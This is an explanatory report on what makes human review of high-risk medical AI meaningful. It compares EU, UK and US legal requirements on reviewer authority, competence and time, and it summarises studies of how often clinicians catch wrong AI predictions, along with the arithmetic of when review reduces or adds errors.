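# What makes human review of high-risk AI predictions in medicine meaningful: override authority, review time and reviewer competence

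## What do laws and regulators require of the reviewer?

The rules for reviewers come from separate branches of law with different purposes, and one reviewer can fall under several at once. In the European Union, the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, treats review as part of product safety. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats it as a protection against decisions made by a machine alone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether a clinician can check the reasoning behind a piece of software, while several states allow only licensed professionals to refuse care on an insurer's behalf. Most of these texts mention the reviewer's competence or authority, and some mention both, but they hardly mention review time.

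### What the EU AI Act puts on the vendor and on the hospital

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the hospital, screening programme or insurer that uses it). Article 14 applies to the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an entry in its online edition of the amended Act, a high-risk system must reach the deployer in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar means. The system must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. All these requirements apply "as appropriate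 and proportionate".

These are requirements on the software and its instructions. A provider could plausibly meet the override clause with a working reject button, and the automation-bias clause with a clear warning and some training material. Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether reviewers press the button when the AI prediction is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for reducing the bias as asymmetric between providers and deployers. That asymmetry is awkward in a hospital because the vendor designs the screen, but the hospital decides how many cases a reviewer has to get through in a morning and how it treats a reviewer who often disagrees with the AI.

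The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the Act's most direct statement about the reviewer, and it makes the employer responsible for the reviewer's authority and competence. It does not mention review time. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough minutes per case, but the hospital could answer that the next paragraph of the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures indicated by the provider.

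The AI Act contains one hard rule about reviewers, but it does not cover medicine. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric traits, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If two radiologists read a mammogram, they do so because of screening policy, and the AI Act would allow one.

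Most clinical AI enters the EU AI Act's high-risk class through medical device law. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Taylor Wessing's law firm briefing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, mentions only a narrow group of self-certified products that may not be high-risk, such as certain devices in the lowest device risk class. Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses, also classes emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing as high-risk.

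The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that adding a clinician does not lower a system's risk class. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission's reason is that human involvement cannot change the purpose or the area for which a system is intended. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by promising that a doctor will sign off, since that sign-off is already one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

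### When the European duties begin

Neither article binds hospitals yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first of the old deadlines, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Compliance guides from earlier in the year are therefore out of date on these deadlines. For example, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, told hospitals to be ready by August 2026. They also cited an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of surveyed hospital representatives felt ready.

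The transitional rule may matter more than the dates. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that day. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that a hospital installed in 2026 and left essentially unchanged could run for years without being subject to Article 14 or Article 26. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may include some publicly run hospitals. Vendors revise this kind of software often, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how large an update must be to count as significant.

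The same amendments weakened a duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, because legislators accepted complaints that the stricter version burdened small firms. The main competence requirement for reviewers will therefore be the clause in Article 26, once it applies.

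There is still little detail on how to comply. Companies that follow harmonised technical standards are presumed to comply, but these standards have missed two deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest in development. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which would be the natural place to explain what "support" means.

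Medical devices might still be removed from this scheme. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move them to a different part of the Act's annexes, where sectoral law takes precedence. The negotiators of the July amendments had rejected a similar move. The European Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations with an interest in independent testing, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

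According to the recitals of the July amendments, the Act does not, for most purposes, apply directly to products in that other part of the annexes. Their own sectoral laws are to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 instead. Those articles include the vendor's design duty (Article 14) but not the hospital's duty to appoint a competent reviewer (Article 26). Unless the new device law supplied a replacement for Article 26, vendors would still have to provide a reject button after the move, but hospitals would no longer have to appoint someone competent to use it.

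### Rules that stop applying once a human is involved

Human review has a different function in data protection law, where it can determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. This article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, and these are narrower when the decision uses health data. If a person truly takes part in the decision, it is not based solely on automated processing, so the patient does not have the article's specific right to demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 alone therefore gives an organisation a reason to include a reviewer but little reason to make that reviewer effective.

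Guidelines on automated decisions from European data protection authorities, revised in 2018 and later endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, warn that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". It should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but they are the clearest official description in Europe of how meaningful review differs from a formality, and they predate the AI Act by several years.

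In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. It held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. How far this reasoning applies to medicine is uncertain. Taken at face value, it suggests that an AI prediction which staff nearly always follow might legally be the decision, regardless of who signs off afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR may itself change, since the Commission has proposed amendments to the regulation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes those as still under negotiation.

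The UK has turned part of the European guidance into a statutory test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The definition does not mention authority or competence, which are covered in guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Under that guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

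The 2025 Act loosened the rules for most automated decisions but kept tight limits on those that use health data, so the rules that apply in medicine still depend on the quality of the reviewer. Rules specific to medical AI may follow. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, makes recommendations for a future framework.

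In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not examine it before sale. To qualify, the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it. The software must also work with medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily use, support a health professional's decision on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and not analyse medical images or signals.

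In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets these tests. For software to pass the review test, its developer should tell the professional what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data went into it, how its logic works in plain language and how it performed in validation. Before the revision, the FDA treated software that gives a single recommendation rather than a list of options as a regulated device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

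This exemption is almost the only part of the law that considers how much time the reviewer has. Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify, because a professional in an emergency has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance linked this to automation bias, which the agency expected to increase in urgent situations where the user cannot weigh other information. An alarm for imminent deterioration is therefore a device, and its maker has to meet the FDA's requirements. The rule is sensible but limited, since it determines which products are regulated and does not give clinicians more time to review them. The exemption requires only that review be possible, and the FDA does not check afterwards whether professionals using exempt software did any, because it regulates manufacturers and not medical practice.

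### Insurers may approve by machine but not refuse

American states have gone further with insurers than with hospitals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI in utilisation review, the process of deciding whether requested care is medically necessary. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make that determination, and must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The tool may not base its output solely on a group dataset. SB 1120 specifies the reviewer's competence more precisely than the AI Act does because it ties that competence to the case under review, so an insurer would struggle to justify having a dermatologist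 review a request for spinal surgery.

Other states have passed their own versions:

- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial on grounds of medical necessity individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.
- Texas's SB 815 bars an automated system from making an adverse determination, wholly or partly.
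- Nebraska's LB 77 is weaker, since AI may not be the sole basis of a denial but may evidently be most of it.
- Maryland's HB 820 follows California closely and adds a review of the tool's performance at least every quarter.

None of these laws applies to health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal law governs those plans, which cover a large share of working Americans.

The federal government applies a similar rule in its own pilot, the WISeR model, under which an appropriately licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay for a service. The pilot began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to screen requests in traditional Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, for services the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis.

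The insurer rules all let software approve care on its own but require a human to make any denial. This addresses the harm patients fear most from an insurer, but it leaves wrong approvals without a required human check. Overriding the software here means granting care it would refuse, yet the reviewer usually works for the organisation that would have to pay. In WISeR, the companies receive a share of the spending they avert. The statutes give these reviewers the power to decide, but less protection if their employer dislikes the decisions. Bills protecting clinicians who override are meant to close that gap.

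### The regimes compared

| Rule | In force | What review does in law | Authority | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Dec 2027 (Annex III); Aug 2028 (devices) | Design duty on the vendor | Power to disregard, override, reverse or stop | Understanding of limits, output and automation bias | Not named |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Staffing duty on the hospital | Named | Named, with training | Not named; "support" might cover it |
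| GDPR Article 22 with its guidelines | 2018 | Takes the decision outside the limits on automated decisions | Power to change the decision (guidelines) | Named (guidelines) | Not named |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Feb 2026 | Same function as under the GDPR | Only "meaningful" involvement | Not named | Not named |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Revised Jan 2026 | Takes some software outside device law | Not named | User must be a health professional | Time-critical software cannot qualify |
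| California SB 1120 | Jan 2025 | Reserves medical-necessity decisions for a professional | The professional decides | Licensed, and competent in the clinical issue | No minimum |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | Reserves denials for a medical director | Independent judgement | Medical director | No minimum |
| WISeR | Jan 2026 | Reserves refusals to pay for a clinician | The clinician decides | Appropriate licence | No minimum |

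### No minimum time, no catch rate, and what an inspector could ask for

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a required catch rate, meaning a share of wrong AI predictions that reviewers must correct. Lawmakers could set numerical limits, as US federal law already does by capping the number of slides a cytology technologist may examine in a day. The time limits in insurance law are deadlines that protect patients from delays and, if anything, press reviewers to work faster.

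Existing performance requirements apply to the software rather than the reviewer. The AI Act requires the system to be appropriately accurate, and SB 1120 requires insurers to review their tool's performance and outcomes periodically. Reader studies, which the FDA often expects for software that marks suspicious areas on images, come closest to measuring reviewers. In these studies, clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. The studies use volunteer readers and take place before the software is sold, and the FDA's expectation does not oblige hospitals to repeat them with their own staff.

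An inspector would mostly find paper. Under Article 26 a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, could ask a hospital:

- who oversees each system, and what training and formal powers they have;
- whether staff follow the vendor's instructions for use;
- how the hospital monitors the system, and when it suspended use or reported an incident;
- for the system's automatic logs, which the hospital must keep for at least six months.

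IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to small and medium-sized deployers, says the test is whether deployers can show how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. The adviser often meets deployers who think all this is the vendor's job. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a document on Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, which gives an early indication of how one national authority approaches the subject. Dennstädt and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

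Under the 2018 guidelines, controllers should record in their data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. A data protection authority that doubts this record can ask how often reviewers changed the outcome (the override rate). California requires insurers to open their tools to inspection by the state regulator, and the Texas insurance commissioner may audit an insurer's use of automated systems at any time. An auditor with that access could compare the timestamps of each AI prediction and the human decision that followed, if the system stores both.

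That proviso is a weakness in the AI Act. The Act's article on record-keeping lists minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification, including who verified each match, but it has no such list for medical systems. A hospital could therefore keep lawful logs that do not show who reviewed an AI prediction, for how long, or whether they changed it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for medicine. A cancer that software and reviewer both missed at screening may come to light a year or two later, when the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the log that would show what the reviewer saw. However, the Act also requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and an inspector could reasonably argue that a screening system's logs should be kept at least until the next round.

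## How often do clinicians catch wrong AI predictions?

Researchers have begun to measure the catch rate, the share of wrong AI predictions that reviewers correct. In several recent studies, reviewers corrected fewer than half of the wrong predictions. The rate varies a lot with the kind of error and tends to be higher for errors that reviewers can check at a glance.

### Which false alarms radiologists see through

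The most detailed figures come from breast screening. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) simulated double reading, in which two readers assess the same image, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A commercial AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with those boxes on the screen and could accept, dismiss or add boxes. The researchers planted no errors. Pathology results confirmed the cancers, and the other women had two years of normal follow-up.

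The second readers dismissed 45% of the AI's false alarms across three kinds of benign finding. They dismissed 63% (29 of 46) of those on macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits, and 46% (81 of 177) of those on microcalcifications, which are much finer specks. They dismissed only 21% (9 of 42) of those on masses.

Part of the explanation is probably that some findings are harder to judge from a mammogram alone. Coarse deposits often have a typical harmless appearance, whereas a radiologist may need an ultrasound or a biopsy to tell a benign mass from a cancer. The second readers also had no earlier mammograms, which might have shown that a mass had been unchanged for years.

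The AI's accuracy also differed by finding. All 33 of its marks on macrocalcifications were false alarms, as were 105 of its 121 marks on microcalcifications, but 92 of its 121 marks on masses were real cancers. A radiologist who noticed this pattern would have been right to hesitate before dismissing a marked mass. The low catch rate for masses may therefore reflect sensible caution as much as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag.

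The radiologists were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI, mainly because the second readers dismissed more of its false alarms. They also made corrections more often when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a human (19.1% of cases) than when the researchers concealed this (13.6%). These appear to be percentages of all cases, including those where the first reader was right, so they don't show how often the second readers caught errors. Their scepticism also led second readers, in 13 readings, to dismiss a box that the AI had correctly drawn round a cancer.

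The rates may not hold in a real screening programme. More than a third of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, and Sossavi and colleagues warn that this may have made the readers more vigilant. The paper also lists the AI's manufacturer among its affiliations.

### When the AI marks nothing

A false alarm shows the reviewer where to look, but if the AI misses a cancer, the reviewer has to search the whole image as if there were no AI. In the same study, the first reader, either a human or the AI, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them (38%).

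A study published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026 suggests that AI can make radiologists' search for cancer worse. The test set contained 60 mammograms, including 14 with false-negative and 14 with false-positive AI results, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39% when the AI gave a false negative, compared with 71% without AI. They also fixated less often and for less time in those cases. When reviewing mammograms with these wrong AI results, the radiologists overlooked cancers that they would probably have found on their own.

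False alarms can also mislead readers, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked harmless blood vessel variants as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with these false alarms as unremarkable when they read without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw its marks. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

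### Errors in fluent text

AI-drafted messages and clinical notes usually read well even when they are wrong. To test whether doctors catch the errors, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the wrong drafts without any edits.

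One error was a misspelt drug name and another was outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were more dangerous. One draft overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and another mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the ketoacidosis error. The advice would have been reasonable for a stomach bug, so doctors couldn't find the mistake by proofreading the draft. They had to go back to the original message and work out the diagnosis themselves, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. Even so, 75% of the doctors said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

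There is less evidence on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in the notes of three scribe products but did not measure how many of them clinicians catch. The important errors clustered in areas such as the patient's allergies and medication, examinations that could not have taken place in that consultation, and tests recorded as done when the doctor had only proposed them. These errors may be hard to catch because they can look normal, so the clinician has to compare the note with their memory of the visit.

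More encouragingly, *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not carry over to AI scribes. Speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes the sentence nonsensical, while a scribe can write a coherent sentence about something that never happened. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the clinician has to notice that something is missing.

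Surveys cannot measure what share of AI errors clinicians catch, because respondents can report only the errors they noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those using AI scribes reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, but nobody knows how many errors they overlooked.

Clinicians do much better when finding mistakes is the whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment with 200 radiology reports containing planted errors, such as omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Some of these mistakes are visible in the text alone, so these rates are not fairly comparable with that of the doctors who missed the ketoacidosis. They do show that careless reading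 alone does not explain the low catch rates elsewhere.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) studied conditions closer to routine reporting in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. One radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors when they started from a draft and 0.38 when they started from the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 59 reports, the study could easily have missed a real increase or decrease in errors. Acosta and colleagues do not report how many planted errors remained in the final reports. Four of them worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

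### Partial corrections in radiotherapy

Some wrong predictions are a matter of degree, and a reviewer can correct them only partway. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) studied this in bladder cancer, where the area needing radiation shifts as the bladder fills. Software redraws the outline of that area for each session, guided partly by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum, and a physician corrects it. The researchers searched 213 treatment sessions for places where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, so the software had made these errors itself. Thirteen physicians then corrected the outlines without knowing which method had produced them.

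On average, about 70% of the error remained after correction. The best physician removed 57% of the error, and the worst removed essentially none. Physicians made larger changes to the worse of two outlines in 119 of 169 comparisons, but they stopped too soon. In 151 of the 169, the outline that started further from the true position also ended further from it. The corrections were still worth making. With a 3 mm safety margin, 38% of the test areas would have received less than 95% of the intended dose before correction, compared with 23% afterward.

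In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) had two oncologists edit AI outlines and also draw their own by hand. Editing brought the AI outlines closer to those of an expert panel. But for the treatment target and the rectum, the edited outlines were generally no better than the hand-drawn ones.

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, show how much the type of error matters even when the same people review the same plans. They entered wrong data for five of 20 automatically generated prostate plans and asked five medical physicists to check all 20. These were human input errors, so the study tests the review of automated work, not of AI mistakes. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct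 one.

The physicists did far worse with the safety margins around the treatment target. Two never commented on the margins and missed every error. The other three caught every error but wrongly flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct cases. Checking a margin takes awkward measurements in three dimensions, whereas a prescription is a number that a physicist can compare with the protocol. For half of the plans, the researchers noted in the structure names whether the margin was standard, but this made no difference.

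### Explanations did not protect clinicians from biased AI

Many developers have hoped that reviewers would catch more errors if they could see the basis for a prediction. The usual method for images is a heatmap, which highlights the areas that contributed most to the prediction. If the heatmap highlights an irrelevant part of the image, the reviewer should doubt the prediction.

In a 2023 randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that a systematically biased AI cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that image explanations gave no significant protection. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy as 61.7% with the biased AI and 63.9% when explanations accompanied it. The AI is now old, but the trial measured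 how clinicians respond to wrong advice, which newer software does not obviously change.

Later work with natural errors found a similar pattern. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 94 student and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-ray images. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and a confidence percentage. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback generally improved the participants' accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

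Heatmaps may help most when the AI has relied on the wrong part of the image. If it has located a benign mass but misclassified it as cancer, the heatmap will highlight the mass without helping the radiologist determine what it is.

### Do the experiments carry over to practice?

Most of the experiments use AI output with many more errors than a hospital would tolerate from a product in daily use. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 22% of the drafts were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI suggestions in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were simulated and were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. In a newer test of six breast radiologists, researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

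It is unclear which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors may make reviewers more alert, and they would then catch fewer in practice, after a product has been right for weeks. Biro and colleagues suspected that the mostly correct drafts had dulled the doctors' attention even in a short test. But volunteers in a simulation know that no patient will come to harm, so they may take less care than they would with a real message.

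The planted errors may also be less serious than the researchers intended. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents a method for scoring radiology reports, used planted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant, often because the added finding was benign. Leaving such an error uncorrected lowers the catch rate but doesn't harm the patient.

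Simulations can also force clinicians to deal with drafts they would normally ignore. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the AI drafts available. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. Fewer wrong drafts therefore probably reach patients than the simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests. But clinicians presumably pick the drafts that look good, and such a draft can still miss a child's ketoacidosis.

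A better test is to track the errors a model makes during real care. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, in which assessors found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of these, 67 appeared in the final documentation. If the other 48 count as caught, the catch rate was about 42%, not far from the one-third in the simulation with patient messages. However, a harmful recommendation in the notes does not necessarily injure the patient. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

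Radiology offers the best evidence that review can work well enough in live use. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists at a US health system wrote from AI drafts with the same number from before they had the AI. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which ones involved AI, and found no difference in accuracy. The radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports (0.14%) and 16 of the earlier ones (0.13%). For a typical chest X-ray, their edits amounted to about 31% of the draft's word count, so they were not simply signing the drafts.

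Huang and colleagues did not report what share of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, and their results are compatible with a low catch rate. If 3% of drafts contained a serious error and radiologists caught a third of them, the AI's errors would remain in 2% of the final reports. A comparison of 400 reports with 400 others could easily miss that increase, especially as radiologists also make errors without AI. A low catch rate does less damage when the AI is seldom wrong, but it still matters to the patients whose reports contain the errors.

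Reviewers may also change how they review as they get used to a tool. In Human-AI Coevolution's *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, a study of five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, the share of AI reports they accepted without revision rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over seven batches. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The acceptance rate alone does not show whether the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI or had started to check it less.

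### Catch rates compared

Some of these studies measured a loss of accuracy, which cannot be converted into a catch rate. The table marks those results as such.

| Source | Reviewers | Material | How the errors arose | Catch rate or loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sossavi and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Mammograms of 220 women | Natural AI false alarms | Macrocalcifications 63%, microcalcifications 46%, masses 21% |
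| Sossavi and colleagues | 4 radiologists | Same mammograms | Natural misses by AI or human first readers | 38% |
| AuntMinnie on the July 2026 study | Radiologists | 60 mammograms | Test set with 14 AI false negatives | Loss: sensitivity 71% to 39% |
| PcMED Project on Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | 18 drafted messages | Planted in 4 drafts | About 33% |
| Sebin and Karaman Sebin on the Kenyan clinics | Clinicians in 16 clinics | 1,469 encounters | Natural | About 42% kept out of the final notes |
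| Guberina and colleagues | 13 physicians | Bladder cancer outlines | Natural, over 5 mm | About 30% of the error removed |
| Court and colleagues | 5 medical physicists | 20 automated plans | Planted data-entry errors | Prescriptions 80%, margins 60% |
| Sebin and Karaman Sebin on Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Case descriptions | Deliberately biased AI | Loss: 11.3 points of accuracy |
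| *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* | Radiologists and residents | 200 reports to proofread | Planted text errors | 80% to 89% |

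## Does review reduce errors overall, or do reviewers also overrule right predictions?

The catch rate measures only how often reviewers correct wrong predictions. Reviewers also overrule some right ones, and they have many more chances to make this mistake than to catch an error, because a usable AI is right far more often than it is wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors can therefore still introduce more errors than they remove.

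### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no prediction

Suppose an AI predicts whether a patient has a disease, and a reviewer either accepts the answer or flips it. Call the AI's error rate e, the catch rate c and the wrong-override rate f. A patient can then end up with a wrong answer in two ways. Either the AI errs and the reviewer lets the error pass, which happens in e × (1 − c) of all cases, or the AI is right and the reviewer flips the answer, which happens in (1 − e) × f of them. Together these give:

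error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is simply e. Review therefore reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

The left side counts the errors that the reviewer removes, and the right side counts those that the reviewer adds.

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 50% of its wrong predictions but also overrides 3% of its right ones. Among 10,000 predictions, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are right. The reviewer corrects 250 of the wrong ones and overrides 285 of the right ones, so 535 patients get a wrong answer instead of 500, and the error rate rises from 5% to 5.35%. Review adds errors here because the AI makes 19 times as many right predictions as wrong ones.

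Another reviewer of the same AI might catch 90% of its errors and wrongly override only 0.9% of its right predictions. This reviewer would correct 450 errors and add about 86, leaving about 136 in total, an error rate of 1.4%. Both reviewers would override about 5.4% of all predictions, so an inspector could not tell the good reviewer from the harmful one by the override rate alone.

The share of overrides that are right is more informative. Both sides of the inequality are numbers of overrides, so review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. This share is 47% for the careless reviewer and 84% for the careful one. A hospital could estimate the share by following up a sample of overridden cases, without rechecking the thousands the reviewer accepted.

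A radiologist's decision to dismiss an AI alarm is harder to check than a decision to recall a woman the AI had cleared. After a recall, further tests usually show within weeks whether she has cancer. After a dismissed alarm, the woman usually goes home without more tests, and a mistake comes to light only if a cancer appears later.

A more accurate AI also leaves less room for wrong overrides. The table shows the highest wrong-override rate at which review breaks even.

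| AI error rate | Right predictions for each wrong one | Break-even wrong-override rate, catch rate 50% | Break-even wrong-override rate, catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

If an AI errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors reduces errors overall only if they reject fewer than about one in 200 right predictions. A reviewer who catches half of the errors but wrongly overrides 3% of right predictions would reduce errors overall with an AI that errs 10% of the time. If the vendor halves that error rate to 5%, the same reviewer, working in the same way, adds more errors than they remove.

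The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers. When an AI proposes one diagnosis out of hundreds, a reviewer can replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, which raises the override rate without correcting the error. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, although in screening some are clearly more harmful than others.

### When a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm

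A false alarm in breast screening leads to more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and days or weeks of anxiety, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Suppose that one missed cancer does as much harm as w false alarms. A reviewer who checks only the women the AI flags for recall then reduces overall harm if the number of false alarms removed exceeds w times the number of cancers dismissed. If w is 20, more than 95% of the overrides have to be right, compared with more than half if the two errors were equally harmful.

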